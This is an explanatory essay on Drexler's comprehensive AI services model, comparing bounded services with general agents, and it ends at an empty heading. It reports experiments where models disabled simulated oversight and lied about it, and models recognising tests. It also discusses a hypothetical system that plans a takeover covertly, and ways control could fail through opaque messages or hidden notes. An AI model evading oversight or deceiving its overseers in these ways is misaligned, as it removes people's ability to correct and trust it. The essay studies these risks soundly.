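# Can Comprehensive AI Services Match a General Agent Without Its Dangers?

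## What an AI service is, what a general agent is, and what is being asked

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that the engineer K. Eric Drexler presented in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report published by the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, general intelligence is a property of a whole collection of AI systems, each of which does a limited job. Some of those systems make new ones, so the collection can grow to cover work that nobody foresaw. Drexler argued that such a collection could deliver the value of general-purpose AI and avoid the risks of AI agents that modify themselves.

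Drexler was arguing against a view that had long shaped the study of advanced AI, which pictured it as a single machine with a goal of its own. Researchers had borrowed this abstraction from idealised models of human decision-making. Drexler thought that working AI systems looked quite unlike it, and he proposed to start from what they do, which is perform tasks for people. His claim concerns both capability and safety, and nobody can test either part without first settling what counts as a service and what counts as an agent.

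### Services, models and agents

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This wording comes from Rohin Shah's summary of the proposal, which has the same title as Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler defines services more loosely as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program, and argues separately that practical tasks have natural limits. Shah's definition is more useful because it includes these limits, and most of the case for safety depends on them.

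Translating a letter is an everyday example of an AI service. The system takes in text and returns it in another language, which completes the job. In a 2018 talk that shares the report's title, Drexler described a translation system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. He doubted that anyone should call it an agent, however much knowledge it contained.

The letter is also a bounded task, meaning one with a fixed end, a fixed budget and a limited scope of action. "Translate this lease into Polish by noon, spend no more than a dollar, and touch no other file" is bounded. "Make sure my landlord and I never quarrel again" is not, because the work is never finished and almost any action might help. A bounded task can still require more knowledge than any human translator has.

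Many services today run on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. For example, the same model can enable a chatbot to draft an email, explain a tax form and repair a spreadsheet formula. A foundation model alone is neither a service nor an agent, and what it becomes depends largely on what people build around it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example that a language model can describe investment strategies, while an agent can carry out the trades. The paper attributes an agent's autonomy to how its developers configure it, not to the tools it can use.

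Definitions of "agent" vary widely. A standard 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig applied the word to anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts through many uncertain steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes minimum requirements for calling a system an agent, and a spectrum from less to more agentic for systems that meet them.

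Drexler did not think "agent" had a sharp definition. In the talk he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it was best thought of as directed toward goals, planned in some way and interacted with the world. A self-driving car meets those criteria and also provides a service. Drexler accepted this, and his model treats agents as one kind of product among others. Contrasting services with agents is therefore a common mistake. The relevant contrast is between a collection of services and a general agent, a single AI system that can take on nearly any task and pursue goals over long periods, making its own decisions. The closest everyday comparison is a chief executive whose only instruction is to make the company prosper, and who decides year after year whether to borrow, hire, sue or sell, although a general agent could also do the work of every employee.

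An orchestrator falls between a single service and a general agent. It splits a job, assigns the parts to other systems and combines their results, much as a building contractor coordinates a plumber and a roofer. Drexler did not use the term, but he expected some services to coordinate others. Orchestrators are the hardest case for his scheme. One that books a flight and a hotel is plainly a service, but one that runs a two-year project and decides for itself what the project needs next begins to resemble a general agent.

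### General and agentic are different properties

"General" describes the range of things a system can do, while "agent" describes how it does them. The two words are used together so often that people take one to imply the other. Drexler said he chose "comprehensive" over "general" because those who say "artificial general intelligence" tend to mean an agent. Yet the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence by performance alone, without reference to goals, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

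Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, scored four systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions, including autonomy (acting without outside direction) and generality (working across different kinds of task). A Waymo self-driving car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, got 3 and 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools got 3 and 3. These systems are old now, and the scores are two researchers' judgements, not measurements. The ordering is still instructive. The most autonomous of the four was less general than either chatbot, which could not happen if the two properties were one. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves count generality as one ingredient of agency, a choice that their own scores make look a little awkward.)

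For the question of safety, the most useful contrast is between what a system knows and whether its work has an end.

| | One bounded task | An open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad knowledge** | A translation system that knows law, chemistry and history, and stops when the text is done | A general agent with instructions to make a company prosper indefinitely |
| **Narrow knowledge** | AlphaGo, playing one game to its end | A program that knows only how to break into computers, with the aim of disrupting as many as it can |

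Drexler most wanted people to notice the upper left cell, because the older picture did not allow for it. The lower right cell shows that a system can be dangerous without being general, and Drexler named a hacking program of roughly this kind among the things that scared him. The self-driving car belongs in the lower left. It makes its own decisions at every junction, but the trip ends, so autonomy and open-endedness are also separate. Real systems will often fall between the columns. A customer-service system closes each complaint in minutes, but its assignment to keep customers happy may run for years.

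### What people fear from a general agent

The best-known worry is about systems with open-ended goals. Suppose a system is directed at some outcome in the indefinite future. That outcome becomes less likely if someone switches the system off, rewrites its goal or cuts its supply of computing power. Staying on, keeping the goal intact and gathering resources are therefore instrumental goals, meaning useful steps toward almost any such outcome. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990, in which a machine with the modest aim of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that aim by turning every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew up a list of instrumental goals that adds improved intelligence and better technology to these.

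A 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues about agents that learn from rewards, cited in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), gives this some mathematical support. It shows that for most reward functions, the best policy keeps a wide range of options open, which is a form of seeking power. The theorem is about optimal behaviour, and a trained system may not behave optimally. The argument also requires the goal to extend into the future, and Drexler's reply depends on that condition.

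A separate objection is that the agent Drexler criticised is opaque. It combines the machinery for acquiring new abilities with the abilities themselves in a single system, with no internal boundaries where an inspector could examine what passes between them. Complex goals make this worse. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, anyone can check a document summariser by comparing its summaries with human-written ones, but a system that plans over long periods and trades one value against another may produce results that people cannot easily judge.

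An agent that rewrites itself while it works may soon differ from the system that passed the tests. Ordinary software changes between releases, so its makers can test each release before anyone relies on it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Code lists self-improvement and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes.

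Finally, a general agent combines many abilities in one system, so an ordinary fault can spread to every kind of work it does. A worse possibility is that it resists correction, which depends more on the combination of abilities than on any single one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system could escape control only if it could hide its behaviour from monitors, plan and act in complicated environments, and thwart attempts to control it. Uuk and colleagues describe a similar idea from Aguirre, who places the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

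Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of whether real systems behave this way, covering eight relevant properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that rates the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The studies found some signs of most of these properties, but in settings so artificial that the results may not carry over to ordinary use. The grading covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and at least one verdict already looks dated. On balance, the studies went against situational awareness, a model's ability to use facts about its own circumstances, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly recognise test prompts as tests. Experts remain divided, and some consider loss of control implausible.

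A system can have some of these liabilities without the others. A large foundation model is opaque and holds many abilities in one place even when it performs only bounded tasks. A collection of services that all run on one such model would avoid the open-ended goal and the self-modification, but would keep a fair amount of the opacity and the concentration of abilities.

### Three questions and how to judge the answers

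Capability parity is the claim that a collection of AI services can stand in for a general agent. For this to be true, the services must match the agent's range, meaning they can do every task it could do, and its performance, meaning they can do those tasks about as well and as cheaply.

Shah's summary shows why the range of tasks services can do should be considered separately from how well they do them. He accepts that services could cover any task, because almost everything people do can count as a task, including making a new service. But he expects that a single agent, once someone can build one, would outperform services at most tasks. His reason is that end-to-end training, which means training a whole system at once on the final result instead of assembling it from separately specified parts, had already proved more successful in computer vision and language processing. Shah and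 Drexler therefore agree about range but disagree about performance, so showing that services *can* do some job doesn't settle their disagreement.

Shah explains specialisation by comparing a racecar with a bus. Engineers optimise the racecar for speed and the bus for carrying passengers, and nobody builds a "generally capable vehicle". A town with enough kinds of vehicle can manage any journey. Whether its fleet is better than one machine that does everything depends on how good that machine is and how much time passengers lose changing between vehicles.

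If services can't match a general agent, a third question is whether their safety advantage is still worth having. The answer depends largely on the size of the performance gap, because a safer design protects people only if it is used. Few people would object to a translation that took two seconds longer, but a company would have more reason to object if its rival finished projects in half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that those who deploy AI may come under pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Whether services are safer at all also needs separate evidence. Drexler himself wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

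The evidence comes from fields as different as translation, programming and mathematics, but the same few tests apply in each. A test of range should measure how much of the work the AI systems did and how much unacknowledged work people did for them. Performance comparisons mean little unless the systems use equal resources. If a team of agents beats a single agent while using ten times the computing power, the result may show only that computing power helps.

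The tests of safety are harder to quantify. A service is bounded only if its behaviour stays within its limits, and instructing it to do so is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The parts of a system are visible if an outsider can read what passes between them, even if nobody can read what goes on inside them. Checks must also be independent. Drexler counted on diverse systems to review one another's work, but two services built on the same foundation model may miss the same errors.

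## Drexler's 2019 proposal: how services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler's case that AI services could match a general agent's capabilities rests on AI research. That research consists of tasks, and AI was already taking over some of them when he wrote. He argued that a collection of services could therefore extend itself to any job people want done, leaving little for a general agent to add.

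### Research as a set of human tasks

The argument starts from the assumption that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI will automate and speed up AI research too, which will bring further advances.

By 2019, programs were already doing some of this. They searched for good network architectures and for better versions of the algorithm that adjusts a network during training, and they chose hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training begins. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. In his 2018 talk, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that one such laborious job would need human judgement. Drexler answered, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind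 then published a method that outperformed people at choosing hyperparameters.

In Drexler's account, AI progress can accelerate without the single machine of older accounts, which repeatedly rewrites itself and gets better at doing so. Designing chips, writing benchmarks and inventing training algorithms are loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires competence at everything. A better tool for one job helps the people or systems building tools for the others, so the field speeds up even though no system in it modifies itself. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives a historical example. Researchers once worked out gradients, the formulas a training program uses to adjust a network, by hand. Theano and later software packages automated that algebra, so many more people could do work that had been limited to specialists. This feedback has since become more direct.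 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none of them can yet design its successor alone.

The syllogism is valid, but anyone who accepts its hypothesis, that AI will automate every human task, has already accepted that AI will automate research. The pace of research remains an open question, and even a small share of unautomated work can limit it a great deal. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine of them on work that AI can do ten times faster and one on deciding what to try. With AI, the project would take 1.9 weeks, and even a thousandfold speedup of the nine weeks' work would not bring the total below one week. Drexler accepts this in his later essay, where he argues that removing one bottleneck changes little, but removing all of them would be a revolution.

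The syllogism also doesn't show that *services* will do the research. A single general agent could take over the same tasks one after another. Drexler expects many tools because he thinks the tasks are loosely coupled. That is a claim about how research happens to be organised, and it could turn out to be false for the parts that matter most.

### A service that makes services

Any list of services has gaps, and Drexler fills them with a service that develops new services. He reasons that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to acquire new capabilities. Computer systems acquire a capability when someone or something implements a system that has it. An open-ended service for developing services would therefore supply what people want from general intelligence.

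A system that builds a new service need not change in the process. A workshop can build a Greek translator and stay the same, unlike a person who learns Greek. Drexler therefore spends a chapter separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she can already solve hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, she would still be brilliant at her work. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 definition of an "ultraintelligent" machine, as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, is based on what a system can already do.

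Learning and competence are closely linked in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. The manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains on it centrally and sends every car an update, so each car does not have to learn to drive separately. With *N* cars on the road, experience accumulates *N* times as fast as with one, and the training cost per car is 1/*N* of the total.

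This matters for capability because being able to learn by a general method falls far short of being competent at everything. In the talk, Drexler asked what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots, and he doubted that these formed a single task. He thought general learning algorithms were quite plausible, but as part of the development process, whose products could stay narrow.

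Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that this division is inefficient. People use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and they pick up new tasks quickly. If many services turn out to need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to put those faculties in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn a new job on the spot, because nobody would have to keep training new services. Ngo thought this kind of learning did not fit naturally into Drexler's model. The model does allow for it, but with a delay.

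### Matching a request to a service

Thousands of services are little use if nobody can find the right one. In chapter 39 Drexler proposes to represent tasks and services in a shared "task space", so that a request lands near the services able to handle it. The technique behind this is the embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a neural network assigns to an item in such a way that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

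cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

Here *q* is the vector for the request and *k* the vector for a service. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors almost always score close to 0, so a score well above 0 means that the two items are alike.

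A simplified example with three dimensions shows how the lookup handles a request to translate a lease. All the vectors have length 1, so the denominator of the fraction is 1 and can be ignored.

| | Translation | Law | Images | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: translate a lease | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Legal translator | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Contract checker | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
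| Photo sorter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The legal translator is the best match, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, few of which have a meaning anyone could label. Drexler suggested training the vectors for requests and services together, so that the distance between them would predict how well a service performs. The vectors could also reflect practical conditions, such as how quickly an answer is needed and whether a mistake would endanger anyone.

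Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of this space. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps are tasks that no service covers. Systems that can learn a new task on demand, an ability called metalearning, handle requests that fall in the gaps. Such a system works like a very large tile that responds slowly the first time, because it needs data and computing power for training. The quick learning that Ngo valued would fit here. If metalearning fails too, the request goes to automated AI research, which covers still more tasks but takes more resources and may have to search for a new architecture or training method.

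There was good evidence that the lookup could run at scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that found 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, and the retailer Alibaba was using it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. But a poor product recommendation does little harm, and the retail evidence doesn't rule out more serious errors, such as matching a request for a drug-dosage calculator to a service that converts recipe quantities. Drexler said his picture of tiles would stand even if another technique did the matching better. By 2023 he thought practice was closer to stable delegation, in which systems keep their roles, than to this kind of lookup.

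### A request that no service covers

Drexler lists the stages of building a new service but does not follow one request through them. Suppose a beekeepers' association wants a hive microphone that warns when a colony is about to swarm. The lookup finds a service that identifies birds by song and another that detects pump faults by sound. Neither is close enough, so the request goes to the service that builds services.

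First, a language service interprets the message and drafts a description of the job. A predictive model of human approval, trained on large bodies of text to estimate what people would welcome or object to, then adds what the beekeepers left out. For instance, they would hate to lose a colony, and their neighbours would object to a device that recorded conversations over the fence. The beekeepers then get clarifying questions, such as how many hours of warning they need and how many false alarms a month they will put up with.

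The answers go into a specification, which sets the limits of the task and, Drexler adds, its permissible side effects. The hive monitor will record one minute of sound every hour, estimate the probability of a swarm, send a text message if the estimate is high, and delete the recording, and it may do nothing else. A design service proposes two ways to build the monitor, by adapting the birdsong network or by training a small new one, and a rival service looks for flaws in both.

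Training requires recordings from hives with known swarming dates. If nobody has any, the association must put out microphones and wait for spring. Once a network has learned from the recordings, a separate testing service tries it on hives not used in training, with rain and lawnmowers in the background. Deployment puts the same fixed version in every hive. A monitoring service then counts missed swarms and false alarms, pools the reports, and requests an upgrade if the network does badly with, say, a different breed of bee. The upgrade must also pass the tests before anyone installs it.

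Every stage here is a bounded task, and none requires a system with a lasting goal of its own. Collecting recordings, the slowest part of the job, would also delay a general agent, though one with broader knowledge might need fewer of them. The difficulty for Drexler is the orchestrator's work between stages. The orchestrator has to recognize that the birdsong network is not good enough, decide whether the project is worth waiting until spring, and send the work back to the designers when a test fails. Drexler treats this coordination as one more service.

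### Why many narrow systems

In chapter 38, Drexler pointed to human organisations to explain why specialists should do the work of one broad system. A chemical company employs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They can train at the same time because their subjects overlap so little, and whoever runs the plant needs only a small part of what each of them knows. Drexler expected machines to follow the same pattern. A single system with all these skills would only reproduce the company's departments internally, where they would be hidden from view.

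Drexler's most striking evidence is a 2017 translation network by Shazeer and colleagues. It contained thousands of small, identically designed subnetworks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning without anyone assigning them subjects. The arrangement raised the network's capacity up to a thousandfold.

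The experiment does suggest that broad competence tends to divide into narrower kinds. It is weaker support for a collection of services, because the experts were parts of one network and the divisions between them arose in training. Ngo had no objection to modular AI itself, but he thought it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify what each module does and how it connects to the rest, or even that they be able to understand this, since nobody knows what the best internal divisions are. Without some such requirement, he added, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service without making anything safer.

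Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on conversations and years of background reading and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. That seems right, and today's language models do not split the work this way. But writing one essay is a bounded task, and a single service could do all of it. The example is evidence against dividing work very finely, and it leaves open whether services can be large enough to avoid the problem.

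### What a general agent would add

Chapter 12 has the blunt title "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Some people expected general agents to emerge almost unavoidably once AI could improve itself, and Drexler replied that research can improve AI without any self-improving system. Others thought such agents would be too useful to resist. His answer was that people want the spacecraft design or the proved theorem, and care how good it is and what it costs them in time, money and effort. If services deliver the same results, an agent gives them nothing more to pay for. (He did not conclude that nobody would build one. He thought the dream of AGI popular enough that somebody would, unless others actively prevented it.)

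In Chapter 13, Drexler argues that one agent seems simpler than thousands of services only because we draw a box around something complicated and give the box a name. An agent that can improve itself without limit must contain the equivalent of a fully automated research field. If it can also do any task, it must contain the equivalent of all the services and some way of coordinating them. Fitting all of this inside a single autonomous system is an extra requirement, so the general agent ought to be harder to build. A critic who assumes that some unexplained breakthrough in machine learning would help build the agent should assume that it would help build the services too.

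That last rule is fair, and it rules out many loose comparisons. The rest of the chapter confuses how complex a system is with how hard it is to build. Engineers have to work for the complexity they design themselves. If training can produce that complexity for them, a very complex system may be fairly easy to build, and the box does save effort.

### What language models changed

In 2023, with GPT-4 available, Drexler reviewed his report chapter by chapter. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that language models show how one system can perform a broad range of functions, which makes such a system less complicated to implement, and he judged that this undercut chapter 13 "significantly (but not decisively)". He also conceded, regarding chapter 12, that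 general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had reduced their value.

Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent is worth more than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. He also thought foundation models supported his view, because developers can adapt one model to many tasks, so generality makes specialisation easier.

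*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, describes how a general model that can be adapted to many tasks would change the cost and speed of automation. In its hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. If each task had to be automated from scratch, automation would spread gradually from the most profitable tasks to the least. With a general model, an economy could go quickly from having almost nothing automated to having almost everything automated. The essay acknowledges that generality comes in degrees, so the change need not be abrupt.

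The essay criticises the idea that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, and grants that Drexler may not have intended this. He did not quite intend it, since Chapter 39 suggests looking for a trained network close to the new task and adapting it. But he did not foresee a single network that would be a reasonable starting point for nearly every task. Such a network brings a comprehensive collection of services much closer, but most of the ability is then in the shared model, and anyone who wants a general agent can start from that model too.

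### What holds by definition

Drexler wrote that he defined the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") to be effectively equivalent to the G in AGI ("general"). A comprehensive collection would therefore include a service for any task an agent could do, even building a dangerous general agent. In his view, anyone who proposes a task that an agent could do but the services could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unfeasible or incoherent.

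So the services match the agent's range partly because Drexler defined them that way. Let *S* be the set of tasks that existing services cover, and *B* the set of tasks for which the service-building service can make something that works. The collection covers *S* ∪ *B*, the tasks in either set, and it is comprehensive if these include every task a general agent could do. Since *S* contains only tasks that somebody has already thought of, *B* has to cover the unforeseen ones. The definition answers the naive complaint that a set of narrow tools must always leave something out, but we need evidence to tell whether anyone can build a service-building service that covers enough tasks.

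The definition doesn't include speed. An agent that muddles through a strange request this afternoon and a builder that delivers an excellent service next month both cover the task, though some clients can't wait past this afternoon. Cost depends on repetition. The expense of developing one monitor can be spread over a thousand hives, but not over a request that nobody will ever make again. Ngo doubted that services could combine quality with safety. He thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent. But he agreed with Drexler about the likely order of events, and expected services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system.

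Drexler defines general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so a working service that builds other services would have it. He denied only that general intelligence had to be a thing or an agent, and described it as a pool of functions that many development services provide together. Ngo was unconvinced. He argued that a service that combined others to perform arbitrary new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning skill, and probably runs of unlimited length to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it also had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this overseeing service into bounded services as well, in which case their real disagreement was about how well those services could compete with a single overseer.

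Drexler's later writing gives the general model a larger role. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he still holds that coordinating tools is itself a task and that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", but he also describes language models as powerful general interfaces that understand requests, propose solutions, use tools and help to train other models. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, he writes that being a generalist becomes a specialised role. Such a generalist could handle most stages of the beekeepers' request, from the first message to the training code, and its work would end when the hive monitor passed its tests.

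## Drexler's 2019 proposal: which dangers services are meant to avoid

Drexler's case for safety depends on tasks that end, as the developers' work on the hive monitor does when it passes its tests. He reasons that a system that finishes a job and stops has little use for survival or extra resources. He also argues that a collection of such systems need not behave as one agent, that training can make each one narrower, and that developers can restrict what each one knows and is allowed to do. These arguments depend on different conditions, and some have held up better than others.

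### Tasks that end

Chapter 19 uses one thesis from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to limit what follows from another. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Drexler points out that Bostrom applied the second thesis only to agents whose final goals concern the future. A translation system whose only goal is to translate the current sentence doesn't meet that condition. By the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have a goal that small, so superhuman ability does not by itself make staying switched on useful to a system.

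Drexler then argues that practical work nearly always comes in bounded pieces, like the stages of building the hive monitor, and that clients want each piece finished without undue cost or delay. He finds it hard to think of a bounded human goal that could be met more easily by other means.

In 2019, Richard Ngo pressed Rohin Shah on how short a task has to be. Suppose a service finds that it could do its bounded job better by seizing many more resources. Taking them seems unsafe, but leaving them alone would be irrational by the standard of the service's own goal. Shah answered that the service would take them. He said the hope is that there is no way to seize a lot of resources and put them to good use before the time runs out.

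Some simple arithmetic shows how much this hope depends on the numbers. Suppose a service produces one unit of useful work an hour and has *T* hours. It could instead spend *a* hours getting hold of extra computers and then work *m* times as fast. The detour pays if

*m*(*T* − *a*) > *T*, which is the same as *T* > *am* / (*m* − 1)

If a service spends 30 hours acquiring extra computers that make its work ten times faster, it saves time on any job that would otherwise take more than 33 hours and 20 minutes. An hour's translation is well below that limit, and a month of drug design is well above it. A more capable system might acquire the computers in three minutes, and would then save time even on the translation. The same deadline therefore gives less protection as systems become more capable, which Drexler's appeal to orthogonality overlooks. The translation is still protected because extra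 computers add nothing once the text is right, and because a developer can charge the service for whatever it uses.

Drexler expects instrumental goals to persist in a world of services as "tropisms", a word biologists use for the way a plant bends toward light.

| Instrumental goal | How it returns among services, according to Drexler |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | People scrap software that disrupts its own operation and keep software that is useful (missiles are an exception) |
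| Keeping goals intact | Separate security services guard software against tampering, and also let people upgrade or replace it |
| Greater intelligence | Developers improve AI through research tasks that are mostly separate from the work of the services in use |
| Better technology | Competition drives a host of loosely connected projects, each with an end |
| More resources | Services earn them by being useful, or get them by theft or fraud |

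Drexler compares this to an economy, which grows and acquires resources although nobody seriously thinks it has a will. The comparison is apt, but an economy can do great damage without a will. He also expected that human organisations using AI services would pursue these same goals keenly, so a company trying to grow would have far better tools for doing so.

### Rational parts without a common aim

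In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when someone's choices amount to maximising a quantity. They considered preferences among gambles and set four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
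- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.

If an agent meets all four conditions, it acts as if it assigned each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility, Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance that the gamble yields *x*.

According to Drexler, informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that a group of rational agents would add up to one larger agent. He rejects this in Chapter 6 because there is no standard way to add one agent's utilities to another's, and because game theory has many cases in which rational agents reach an outcome when all of them would prefer a different one.

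A group of services can have no utility function even when each member has one. Suppose three services vote on three designs for a bridge. The service that judges cost ranks them A, B, C, the one that judges safety ranks them B, C, A, and the one that judges building time ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function describes its choices.

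Drexler regards disagreement of this kind as useful to the client, who can have one service propose a design and another attack it. A client can also consult a service's competitor, which makes no sense if the two are really one agent. (He argues separately that such systems would find it hard to collude, which depends a great deal on how different they are.)

This shows that a system of services can avoid acting as one agent, but not that it will. If a developer trained the three bridge services together on a single final score, each would adjust to whatever raised that score, and the group might well develop a common aim. Drexler allows for joint training of services that often work together, so this case is plausible.

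The four conditions are also a poor guide to danger. Drexler notes that a system that never does anything satisfies them, as does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. A group of services that disagree with one another violates the conditions but could still run a harmful project. The danger depends on whether the outcomes being compared are translations of one sentence or states of the world in fifty years, and the theorem does not cover that difference.

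### Optimisation as a restraint

Many people see strong optimisation as the source of danger in advanced AI. For bounded tasks, chapter 8 argues the reverse: the harder developers optimise a system for a task, the less else it can do. Spare abilities take up computing power, and an objective that charges for computing power will favour systems without them. In symbols, which are not Drexler's own, the developer trains for

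score = quality − *λ* × resources used − *μ* × unwanted side effects

The developer chooses *λ* and *μ*, which need not match market prices. A developer worried about a design service could charge it a thousand times the actual cost of its computation. The system with the best score would then be small and quick, with little machinery for planning anything except the design. Drexler writes in chapter 11 that optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He hoped that this would avert even risks that nobody had thought of, because working out a perverse plan would lower the system's score.

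Drexler says explicitly that the restraint disappears if *λ* and *μ* are zero or if the objective has no end. He anticipated changes in cost less well. In Chapter 8 he predicts that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. But with foundation models, it is often cheaper to adapt one broad model than to train a narrow one, so developers can have an economic reason to keep abilities the task doesn't need. Developers who choose to can still remove many of these abilities by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one on a particular job.

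Training for a bounded task may not produce a system with a bounded aim. Training selects whatever scores well, and a system with a longer-range aim might score well too. Shah thought that Drexler had not dealt with this possibility, which researchers call the problem of inner optimisers. If a system could learn to take over only by trying and failing, its developers would see the failures, but Shah worried about a system that makes a plan, realises that the plan requires genetics, reads the textbooks, and acts only when it is confident of success. Penalising computation makes such planning less likely to survive training but does not rule it out, especially for tasks that themselves require a lot of planning.

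### What each part knows, remembers and may spend

In Chapter 9, Drexler concedes that neural networks are opaque and may stay so. He therefore proposes that developers control a system through its inputs and outputs.

A system cannot output information that is missing from both its training data and its inputs, unless it can infer it. Even a clever system can infer only so much. Nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without language, for instance. The same limit applies between components, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever code it uses. For example, the hive monitor receives one minute of sound an hour, so it could not reveal the beekeeper's bank details however intelligent it was.

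Developers can also limit a system's memory by restarting it from a saved copy after every job, so that it keeps nothing from earlier jobs. The system would then have to complete any scheme within one job or hide notes somewhere outside itself. In Chapter 12, Drexler adds that developers can limit a system's size, train it on a narrow curriculum, and test components separately. He argues that a component that predicts human approval is easier to test alone than as part of an agent whose goals might give it a reason to deceive.

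Drexler's most original suggestion is to supply some of a system's abilities through external services. A delivery planner that can use a good map service during training doesn't need to develop its own maps, and each use of the service can be recorded. An overseer can get a rough idea of what a system is working on from the pattern of its requests. A system that organises food production will request cooking and transport services. If it requests instructions for synthesising a nerve poison and putting it in food, that can trigger a warning before anyone has interpreted the system's internal calculations.

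Not all of these controls are still reliable. A service built on a foundation model already contains a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, so its developer can no longer rely on limited knowledge as a safeguard. Restarts, spending caps and restricted access still work because the developer imposes them from outside the model. Developers can also still keep records of which service called which.

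It is less certain that people could read the messages services send each other. Shah expected services to become more opaque as developers integrated them more closely, which would make it harder to tell what any one of them doesn't know. Drexler had suggested to him in correspondence that services might communicate in vectors instead of words. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his online remarks, Drexler accepts that even messages in human language may be hard for people to interpret. He sees strong advantages in vectors and expects AI systems to be able to explain such messages, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

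### The plan-maker and the plan-executor

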